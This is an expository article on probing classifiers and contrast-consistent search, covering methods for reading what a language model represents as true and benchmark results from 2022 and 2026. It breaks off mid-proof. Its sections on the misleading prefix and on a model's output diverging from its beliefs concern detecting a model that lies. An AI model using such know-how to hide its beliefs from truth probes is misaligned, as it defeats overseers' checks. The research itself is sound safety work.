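# Contrast-Consistent Search and the Complexity of Unsupervised Probes

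## What is a probe, and why does its complexity matter?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for training a small classifier on a language model's internal states without labelled examples. Its inventors proposed it as a way to find out what a model represents as true, which can differ from what it writes. Such classifiers are called probes. Researchers have trained them on neural networks since about 2015, mostly with labels, and they disagree about what a probe's success shows. A probe may answer correctly because the model's internal states already contain the answers, or because the probe learned to produce them from its own training data. The more complex the probe, the harder it is to rule out the second explanation. This debate began in computational linguistics, with probes for parts of speech and sentence structure, and the same concepts apply to probes for truth.

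### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It works in layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, and the following layer computes new lists from these. Such a list is a hidden state, or activation. The small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, write $a_i^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. Only the hidden state at the last layer, $L$, enters the prediction directly:

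$$p(w_{i+1} \mid w_{\le i}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W a_i^{(L)})$$

Here $W$ is a matrix that gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers in a hidden state. The model learned whatever they encode about grammar or the world during training, and probes are one way to look for it.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model over a set of texts, records the hidden state $h$ at some layer for each text, and fits a classifier that predicts a property of the text from $h$. The model itself stays fixed. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

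$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The term $w \cdot h$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weight vector $w$, considered apart from its length, is a direction in the space of hidden states. In a supervised probe each text also has a label $y_i$, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

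$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

This is logistic regression. With more than two classes, the vector $w$ becomes a matrix with one row per class. A multilayer probe adds one or more layers of non-linear units between the hidden state and the output, so it can fit relations that no weighted sum can.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear classifier probe as a tool for studying the layers of a network one at a time. They found that the classes became steadily easier to separate linearly at deeper layers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the general idea to 2015 work on word vectors by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues. The practice has changed little since. *LPASS* (2025) describes a linear probe after each layer of a language model and gives the number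 of lines in a piece of code as an example of a property to predict.

Belinkov found that researchers take a probe's high accuracy as a sign that the hidden states are of good quality, or that information in them is readable or extractable, often without defining these terms. Linear probes allow a more specific argument. A weighted sum is about the least computation a classifier can do, so if it is enough to predict a property, the model has presumably done the rest of the work. Even then, the accuracy shows only a correlation between the hidden states and the property. Belinkov reports an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where some property never varied, which made it useless for the models' task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the hidden states.

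### Two explanations of one score

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a hidden state preserves everything in the input text, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled data can learn any task from it, including tasks for which the model has done no useful work. High accuracy could therefore mean either that the hidden states encode the property or that the probe has learned the task.

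Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, wrote both possibilities into one equation. Let $T$ be the label, $R$ the hidden state, $p$ the true distribution of labels given hidden states and $q$ the distribution the probe predicts. The probe's expected loss is then

$$H(p,q) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and it is the same for every probe. The mutual information, $I(T;R)$, is the part of that uncertainty that the hidden state removes. The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A low loss can therefore come from informative hidden states or from a probe that has fitted the relation well. Because the KL term is never negative, no probe can have an expected loss below $H(T) - I(T;R)$ on fresh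 data. A complex probe can "learn the task" by carrying out a long computation on information that the model left in raw form, but it cannot create information that the hidden state lacks.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy was a control task, which measures how well a probe can learn something there is no reason to expect the model to represent. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which means labeling each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, adjective or past-tense verb. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus, and the hidden states came from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

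1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. For each word draw one of the 45 tags at random, with roughly the frequencies that the tags have in real text.
3. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word carries the tag drawn for it, whatever the sentence around it.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the same hidden states with the random tags, and test it on other sentences.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on real tags.

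The random tags follow no rule, so the only way to predict them is to identify the word and recall its tag. A probe can still score well on new sentences, because most of their words also occurred in training. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in step 5 selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on real tags, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

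| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Dropout, which switches units off at random during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it did not improve selectivity here. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better. Even the linear probe, the simplest design in the table, has a good deal of room for memorising, since it can recall random tags for 71% of word occurrences.

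The simplest probe was, however, less accurate on a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. It scored 89.0%, compared with 92.3% for a probe with one hidden layer, but the larger probe's selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang's interpretation is that some grammatical information may be present in a form that the simple probe cannot use. The two accuracies alone do not rule out that the larger probe learned to make up the difference itself.

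### Description length and the accuracy-complexity frontier

Selectivity compares two accuracies, and accuracy leaves out how much work it took to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the work directly. Suppose Alice has the hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already hold the same probe, the cost is

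$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A label to which the probe gives probability one half costs one bit, and a label it predicts with near certainty costs almost nothing. But Bob does not hold the trained probe, so Alice has to get that across as well. Voita and Titov use two ways of charging for it. In the variational code she pays for the weights openly:

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[C(\theta)\right]$$

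Here $C(\theta)$ is the cost just given, for a probe with weights $\theta$. Alice and Bob agreed beforehand on a distribution $\alpha$ over those weights, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The further training has to move the weights, the more bits they cost. The online code never sends weights at all:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} C_s$$

Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels uncompressed, using $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe to send the next block in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until all $S$ blocks are sent. Block $s$ takes $C_s$ bits to send with the probe trained on the blocks before it. The total number of bits is small if the pattern shows up after a few examples.

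The two measures can contradict accuracy. At ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's vector does not yet depend on its sentence, a probe with two hidden layers scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but its variational code was shorter for the real tags (163 kilobits against 267). By comparison, sending all 950,028 training labels without a probe would take about 5.2 million bits. Variational training also prunes unneeded units. It shrank the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison at this layer with ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags for all ten.

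Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that such a code depends on the choice of $\alpha$, which a researcher can pick to favour one probe over another. They would rather keep accuracy and complexity apart and report both. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in its family is both more accurate and less complex, and the optimal probes together form a frontier. For linear probes they trace it by minimising

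$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)}) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*$$

where $t^{(i)}$ is the label and $h^{(i)}$ the hidden state of example $i$, for many values of $\lambda$. The nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix, a measure of its size, and a larger $\lambda$ buys a smaller matrix at the cost of a worse fit. For probes with hidden layers they measure complexity by shuffling the labels and checking how many of the shuffled labels the probe can memorise. In a yes-or-no linear probe the matrix $W$ is a single row, so its nuclear norm is just the length of $w$.

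Their results are a reason not to value simplicity for its own sake. On part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, vectors that encode only the word's identity beat the hidden states of the language model BERT at every level of nuclear norm. The task is probably the reason, since looking each word up in a dictionary of training labels already gets 86% in English. On full sentence parsing, which a dictionary cannot do, BERT was clearly better in most of the languages tested. A frontier is informative when shallow features of the text do not reveal the answer, and the same caution applies to a set of true and false statements.

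### Objections to restraining the probe

Not everyone accepts that complexity is a problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing is an attempt to estimate the mutual information between label and hidden state, and that any probe gives a lower bound on it:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy loss. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question rests on a "false dichotomy", because learning the task and finding the information are the same thing. There is also no clear reason to punish memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising a great many words.

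The algebra is correct, but the same paper proves that the quantity doesn't distinguish BERT's hidden states from the raw text. If a model gives different sentences different hidden states, as it almost certainly does, the sentence can be recovered from them, so BERT's hidden states hold exactly as much information about grammar as the text itself. A perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that the field should study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't define ease. For anyone who wants to know what a model has worked out, this concession matters more than the bound, because a powerful classifier with enough labelled statements could learn from the labels which kinds of statement are true, using the hidden states of any model that preserves the wording.

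Zhu and Rudzicz defended the original distinction and tried to show that the two camps' controls are equivalent. Hewitt and Liang had scrambled the labels, and Pimentel and colleagues had proposed scrambling the hidden states instead. Zhu and Rudzicz derived that the errors of the two methods differ only by terms that do not matter for choosing a probe. Their experiments support this less strongly than they claim. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They note that the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlate about as well, but those correlations are also weak (0.06 to 0.18).

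The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the hidden states. This assumption fails in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because the label is a fixed function of the word and hidden states usually encode the word. Li and colleagues saw the effect when they trained logistic-regression probes on random tags, using hidden states from GPT-2 and from a copy whose parameters they had reset to random values. The probe scored 48.75% on the trained model and 35.76% on the random one. A multilayer probe scored 69.58% and 45.71%. They also tested a method that replaces the probe with a trained prefix, a sequence of vectors placed before the text that steers the model into giving the label itself. This method ranked worst of their three by selectivity but best by the other common check, which is whether a method fails on the random model.

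Hewitt and Liang's own figures show the same effect. The linear probe's accuracy on random tags, calculated as its accuracy on the real task minus its selectivity, is 71.2% at ELMo's first contextual layer, 65.2% at its second, and 75.7% when an untrained network replaces both. The control task score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. A control task still seems a fair way to choose between two probes on the same hidden states, but it is much less reliable for comparing layers or models.

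A simple probe can still exploit the wrong information. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, found that a token's hidden state contains a good deal of information about the neighboring words, and they suspect that this may be enough to learn standard grammatical tasks. They argue that restricting the probe helps to estimate how hard the learning was but leaves open what the hidden states encode. *Conditional probing* (2021) partly addresses this by training one probe on a baseline $B$, such as plain word vectors, and another on $B$ together with the hidden state $\phi(X)$, then reporting how much lower the second probe's loss is.

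$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

$Y$ is the label, and the subscript $\mathcal V$ is the family of probes the researcher allows. This removes credit for what the baseline already supplies, but not for shallow features that nobody thought to include in it.

### Three senses of complexity

In this debate "complexity" has meant several things, and arguments about unsupervised probes go wrong when they slide from one to another.

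One measure of a probe's complexity is its capacity, the number of different labellings it can fit. A set of $n$ yes-or-no questions has $2^n$ possible labellings. A linear probe on hidden states with 1,024 entries, the size of ELMo's, can fit every one of them for up to 1,025 examples, unless the examples happen to be affinely dependent. The probe's design and the size of the hidden state determine its capacity before any training. Researchers can get a rough estimate of capacity by training the probe on control tasks or shuffled labels.

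Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a particular trained probe. Capacity and description length can vary independently. Pimentel and colleagues point out in *Pareto Probing* that a penalty on the nuclear norm steers training towards smaller matrices without changing what the probe family can represent, whereas a cap on the rank shrinks the family. A design with very high capacity can still yield a probe with a short description if the data contain a strong, simple pattern, as happened when Voita and Titov trained a multilayer probe on real tags.

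The remaining sense of complexity is the amount of information a probe takes from its labels. A hundred yes-or-no labels carry at most a hundred bits, whatever the size of the probe trained on them. The online code comes closest to measuring this quantity, because it counts the bits about the labels that Bob still needs once he has the hidden states. A probe trained without labels takes no information from them, but its weights can still have a long description, and its design can fit as many labellings as before. Whether training without labels answers the worry about complexity therefore depends on which sense of complexity is meant.

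### Why do without labels?

The main motive for unsupervised probes is that human labels can be wrong or unavailable. To train a probe for whether statements are true, people can label "Paris is in France". But they will mislabel statements about which they share a misconception, and they cannot label statements nobody can check, such as a claim about the behaviour of a program too long for anyone to read. A probe for truth would be most useful in those cases.

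A supervised probe therefore has to learn from statements that people can judge and then generalise to statements they cannot. At least two directions in the hidden states might fit the training data. One tracks what the model represents as true, and another tracks what a person would say, which a model trained to predict human writing probably also represents. The two agree on correctly labelled examples, so the training loss does not distinguish them. Where annotators share a mistake, their labels favour the direction that tracks what a person would say. Alignment researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of getting a model to report what it represents as true, including where no human can verify the report.

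Limiting the probe's complexity does not solve this problem. If the hidden states contain both directions, a linear probe can read either, and there is no reason to expect the right one to score better on selectivity or code length. Training without labels at least removes human judgement as the target, but it then needs another way to single out truth. CCS relies on the principle that any consistent set of beliefs should give opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

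## How does contrast-consistent search work, and how accurate was it?

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned this principle into a training objective. Their method uses a language model's hidden states on a set of yes-or-no questions to train a linear probe of the same form as the supervised one.

The method can only work if the hidden states separate true texts from false ones well enough for a supervised probe to succeed. This requires the model to be able to judge whether a text is true, and to do so while processing it. Burns and colleagues admit that it isn't clear when these conditions hold.

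### From a question to a pair of hidden states

CCS starts by writing out each question twice, once with each answer. In the example that Burns and colleagues give, the question is whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie" is positive or negative. One text consists of the question followed by "positive", the other of the same question followed by "negative", and together they are a contrast pair. The two answers only have to exclude each other. For a question about the topic of a news article, the texts end in "choice 1" and "choice 2", and the question lists one correct topic and one wrong topic in random order. (Building that question takes knowledge of the correct topic, so the data are not label-free in every respect, even though the probe never sees a label.)

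The model then processes both texts, and the researcher records the hidden state of the last token, normally at the last layer. Some models have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. For these models, Burns and colleagues tried the last layer of each part and used the one where CCS generally reached the lower loss. That was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0.

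### Normalisation

The two hidden states in a pair, $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, come from texts that differ in whether they end in "yes" or "no" and in whether they are true. A probe that detected only the last word could give a probability near 1 to every "yes" text and near 0 to every "no" text. Its answers would be opposite and confident on every pair but unrelated to the questions.

To prevent this, CCS subtracts the mean hidden state of the "yes" texts, $\mu^+$, and the mean of the "no" texts, $\mu^-$, separately:

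$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

Subtracting the means prevents a linear probe from assigning probabilities near 1 to all the "yes" texts and near 0 to all the "no" texts, at least on the data used to compute the means. After the subtraction, the weighted sum $w \cdot \tilde h$ averages zero within each group, whatever $w$ is. The sigmoid's input, $w \cdot \tilde h + b$, therefore averages $b$ in both groups. Since probabilities near 1 for all the "yes" texts would need a large positive $b$ and probabilities near 0 for all the "no" texts would need a large negative one, no linear probe can produce both.

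Burns and colleagues also rescale the hidden states, but they consider this less important. They compute the means separately for each prompt wording and each dataset. Applying a trained probe to a new dataset in the same way therefore requires a batch of unlabelled pairs from that dataset, rather than a single question.

### The two losses

The probe assigns each text a probability of being true:

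$$p_i^+ = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h_i^+ + b), \qquad p_i^- = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h_i^- + b)$$

If the answer to a question is "yes" with probability 0.7, it should be "no" with probability 0.3. The consistency loss penalises departures from this rule:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2$$

A probe could satisfy the rule perfectly by giving 0.5 to every text. The confidence loss makes that expensive by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities:

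$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2$$

Training minimises the sum of the two, averaged over all $n$ pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2\right)$$

If the probe gives 0.9 to the "yes" text of a pair and 0.2 to the "no" text, the consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a total loss of 0.05.

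| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a probe gives every text the same probability $p$, its loss per pair is $(2p-1)^2 + p^2$. This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and reaches its minimum of 0.20 at $p = 0.4$, so a trained probe whose loss stays close to 0.20 has learned almost nothing. The row with two zeros shows why the confidence loss isn't enough by itself, because a probe could reduce it to zero by calling both texts false.

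Burns and colleagues start from a random weight vector of length one and train for 1,000 passes over the data. They do this ten times from different starting points and keep the probe with the lowest CCS loss, so this choice needs no labels either. The probability that the answer to a question is "yes" can come from $p^+$ or from $1 - p^-$, and the two rarely agree exactly, so the final prediction is their average:

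$$\tilde p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_i^+ + 1 - p_i^-\right)$$

For the worked pair this is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$. Anything above 0.5 counts as one answer and anything below as the other.

### Which answer is "yes"?

The last two rows of the table have the same loss but give opposite answers. Replacing $w$ and $b$ with $-w$ and $-b$ turns every probability $p$ into $1-p$, so a probe that gave 0.9 to true texts and 0.1 to false ones would give 0.1 to the true ones and 0.9 to the false ones, at the same loss. (If the two probabilities in a pair do not sum to one, the confidence loss changes slightly, from 0.04 to 0.01 for the worked pair. This change is unrelated to truth, and a symmetric version of the loss removes it.) Training therefore sorts the questions into two groups but does not determine which group has the answer "yes".

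Burns and colleagues scored both assignments on the test set and reported the better one. This requires labels, but it uses only one bit of information from them per test set. The 600 labelled questions used to train a typical supervised probe in the same paper could supply up to 600 bits.

Because CCS is scored with whichever sign gives the better test accuracy, it can never fall below 50%, and a probe that answered 30% of the questions correctly would score 70%. Scores from prompting the model are not adjusted this way. If the probe's errors were pure chance, the advantage would be small, since random guesses on 400 test questions would average about 52% under this rule. The advantage is larger for a probe that has found a real feature that happens to be negatively correlated with the correct answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026)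 follows the 2022 paper in choosing the sign this way.

Burns and colleagues propose a way to set the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups and those groups correspond to truth, then one statement is true and the other false, so "both are true" is false and "at least one is true" is true. The group where the probe puts "both are true" is therefore the false group. This works only if the model represents the truth of compound statements, and the test would return an answer even if the groups reflected something other than truth. Burns and colleagues describe the idea "in principle" and did not use it for their results. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, 2023) used conjunctions of this kind to make CCS fully unsupervised.

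*CCS-Lib*, a maintained software package by Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025), instead avoids the ambiguity with Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's score by one learned number and adds another. A negative multiplier reverses the sign. Platt scaling ordinarily fits these two numbers to labelled examples, but Laurito and colleagues do not specify what their version fits them to.

### Accuracy in 2022

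Burns and colleagues tested six models that are now old (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) on ten datasets. The datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one text implies or answers another, how a story continues, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and physical common sense. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced so that both answers were correct equally often, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. Each dataset had about nine prompt wordings.

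The paper compares CCS with two other methods. The first was to prompt the model and take whichever answer it gave the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the paper's main baseline, calibrated prompting, moves the threshold until the model gives each answer half the time. This suits the datasets, which were balanced between the two answers, and it raised the average accuracy of prompting from 62.8% to 67.2%. The second method was a supervised probe, a logistic regression that took both hidden states of a pair as input.

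| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated prompting | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, four points more than calibrated prompting. These averages leave out a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. Burns and colleagues put the standard error from sampling questions at 0.8 points or less, so chance in which questions were sampled is unlikely to explain the four-point difference.

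The choice of models matters more. T5 accounts for over three-fifths of the total gain, and without it the average advantage over calibrated prompting is just under two points. CCS was more accurate on four of the five models and less accurate on RoBERTa. It depended less on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across wordings of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

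The supervised probe was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS. This may mean that the hidden states contain a lot of readable information about the answers that CCS fails to find. But the supervised probe may also have learned part of each task from its labels, an objection Hewitt and Liang raised about probes in general. The gap is largest on RoBERTa (17.7 points) and GPT-J (16.4). GPT-J is the only one of the six models built like today's chatbots, which write one token after another, and CCS has continued to perform poorly on such models. Bashkansky investigated what causes the poor performance, and *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* recommends UnifiedQA to anyone who wants clean results.

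Much of this accuracy does not require the CCS loss or a large dataset. Contrastive PCA averaged 70.1% on the same five models, and CCS sometimes did well after training on a single pair.

### Does CCS just recover the model's output?

A probe on the last layer might only reconstruct the answer that the model was about to give. CCS's higher average accuracy is some evidence against this. Burns and colleagues also found evidence against it in T5 and UnifiedQA, where CCS was more accurate in the middle layers than in the final layers, which are closest to the output.

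They also tested a version of DeBERTa that had been trained only to fill in missing words. They gave it Amazon reviews with the word "positive" or "negative" placed before the review, so that the last token had no special connection to the answer. CCS reached 93.7%, while an adapted form of prompting reached 71.6%. The hidden state at the last token evidently contained more information about the sentiment than the model's output at that token. But this was a single dataset, and sentiment is easy to detect. A probe could do well by comparing the tone of the review with the label word, which need not count as a belief.

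### Transfer between datasets

A probe might also learn a quirk of its dataset that correlates with the correct answer. To check, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on every other one, including datasets with different answer words. On most of them, the transferred probe did about as well as one trained on the test dataset. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly better than the 71.2% for CCS without transfer. Burns and colleagues speculate that correct and incorrect answers differ more sharply in the hidden states when the task is easy.

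They conclude that models may have a task-independent representation related to truth, and that CCS approximately finds it. The results make a quirk of one dataset an unlikely explanation, but they are weaker evidence for one shared truth direction, because each new dataset was normalised separately and the better of two signs was chosen for each test set. A direction that pointed towards the true answers in one dataset and the false ones in another would still count as transferring well.

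### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS still works when a model's output is false. They had no established test for deliberate deception by a model, so they tried to mislead the models. Before each prompt, they placed a series of questions with absurd answers, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, that telescopes work using beams from the eye, and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model trained to continue text might keep giving wrong answers in the same style, even if its hidden states still represented the right ones.

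The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy under calibrated prompting from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the hidden states of UnifiedQA's encoder held steady, going from 82.1% to 83.8%, as did the supervised probe, which went from 89.8% to 90.1%. This result is the basis for the paper's claim that CCS stays accurate when a prompt leads the model to give wrong answers.

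On the decoder of the same model, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as prompting did. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that intermediate layers are less tied to the output than later ones, which fits their results on layers. The robustness was also limited to one part of one model. On DeBERTa, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS by 3.1 points and that of prompting by only 0.8.

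A more serious problem, which Burns and colleagues report, is that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. UnifiedQA may therefore have done worse because the prefix was unusual rather than because it contained falsehoods. They do offer some evidence that the model was imitating the prefix. On film reviews without the prefix, UnifiedQA's most probable words were the two possible answers. With the prefix, many of them were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. This looks more like a failure to produce the right kind of answer than a lie. The experiment shows that hidden states can still contain an answer when the output has become unreliable, but it doesn't test whether CCS would find the truth in a model that was lying.

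### A comparison from 2026

More recent results are much less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported answers by language models. Its 17 datasets include trivia, school mathematics, summaries, code and software tool use. Each model wrote its own answers, and another language model marked them as correct or hallucinated by comparing them with reference answers.

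The measure is AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen hallucination than to a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 50%. These are the averages over all 17 datasets for CCS and four of its rivals:

| AUROC (%) | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 56.67 | 57.40 | 60.25 | 60.41 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 57.99 | 63.78 | 59.52 | 61.83 |
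| Perplexity | 66.35 | 73.19 | 64.84 | 68.55 |
| Supervised linear probe | 63.52 | 77.82 | 62.23 | 69.16 |
| Supervised multilayer probe | 74.53 | 78.42 | 75.68 | 73.29 |

CCS did worse on three of the four models than asking the model for a confidence score between 0 and 1. On all four it did worse than perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer and needs neither hidden states nor training. CCS was most accurate on mathematics, with averages from 64.58% to 73.39%, and close to guessing on tool use, at 50.91% to 55.13%. A larger model made little difference. On the seven datasets that the benchmark also ran with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the CCS scores average 59.9%.

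The implementation keeps the original loss and the ten restarts, but after training it uses the labelled training examples to decide whether to reverse the score. This is fairer than deciding on the test set, but the results look slightly odd for a method that does this. Of the 68 CCS scores (17 datasets on four models), ten are within one point above 50% and none is below 50%. If the decision had been based on the training data, a few of the weakest probes would probably have scored below 50%.

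These figures cannot be compared directly with the 71.2% from 2022, since the measure, the models and the questions are all different. The task may also suit CCS less well. If a model gives a wrong answer because it believes something false, a probe that tracked its beliefs perfectly would rate the answer as true, and the benchmark would count that as a mistake. The set-up could also have reduced CCS's performance, because it uses the last available layer by default and the description of the method does not mention normalisation. Still, the supervised multilayer probe scored at least 73% on every model using only hidden states, so the hidden states contained considerably more information about which answers were wrong than CCS extracted.

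## Does training without labels limit which answers a probe can give?

In 2022 CCS was only a few points more accurate than prompting, so much of its appeal came from an argument about what its probes could learn. A supervised probe can memorise the answers it sees in training, as Hewitt and Liang's probes did with random tags. A probe trained without labels has no answers to memorise, so if it answers questions correctly, the answers presumably come from the model.

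This doesn't explain why such a probe should find correct answers rather than some other property of the texts. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If so, a search for a feature with those properties has only a few possible results, and truth is one of them. They also call the probe "lightweight", which suggests that it does little computation of its own. But they don't intend the argument to depend on linearity, since they add that nonlinear probes can work too.

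Burns and colleagues make this argument in terms of the logical structure of truth. The claim that the absence of labels controls the probe's complexity is an interpretation of their argument in the terms of the older debate about probes.

### A few remaining bits

Collin Burns, the first author of the 2022 paper, also gave a more careful version of the argument, which he described as a rough sketch. He accepted that a very capable model might represent several features that behave like truth. One could track what the model itself takes to be true, and another what a human would say. CCS might find either. He thought the problem was solvable if four hypotheses held:

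1. The model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. On an arbitrary question it may help the model to represent whether a claim is true and whether people believe it, but it would rarely help to represent what one particular celebrity thinks.
2. Researchers can list these features with something like CCS, for example by finding one and then searching for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first.
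3. The model's own belief is on the list.
4. Researchers can pick it out without labels.

Picking one item from a list of $k$ takes $\log_2 k$ bits. Burns usually imagined one to three bits remaining at this stage, or two to eight candidates, and he thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. For the simplest case, with one feature for the model's belief and one for human opinion, he suggested using questions that only the model can answer to tell the two apart. The human-opinion feature should then give a probability near one half, while the belief feature should give a confident answer.

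That test assumes that people are uncertain about what they don't know. Where people share a misconception, a feature that tracks what they would say should also give confident answers.

A typical training set in the 2022 paper had 600 questions, which have $2^{600}$ possible labellings. Narrowing these to eight candidates requires 597 bits of information, which the search has to supply without using any answers. Some might come from the loss, and the rest would have to come from the hidden states and the way the probe is trained.

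### Every labelling has a probe with zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not limit which answers a probe can give. They showed that for any labelling of the questions, some probe produces that labelling with the lowest possible CCS loss.

The proof only requires substitution. Let $g_i$ be 1 or 0 for each question, chosen in any way at all, and take the probe that gives

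$$p_i^+ = g_i, \qquad p_i^- = 1 - g_i$$

Its two losses are

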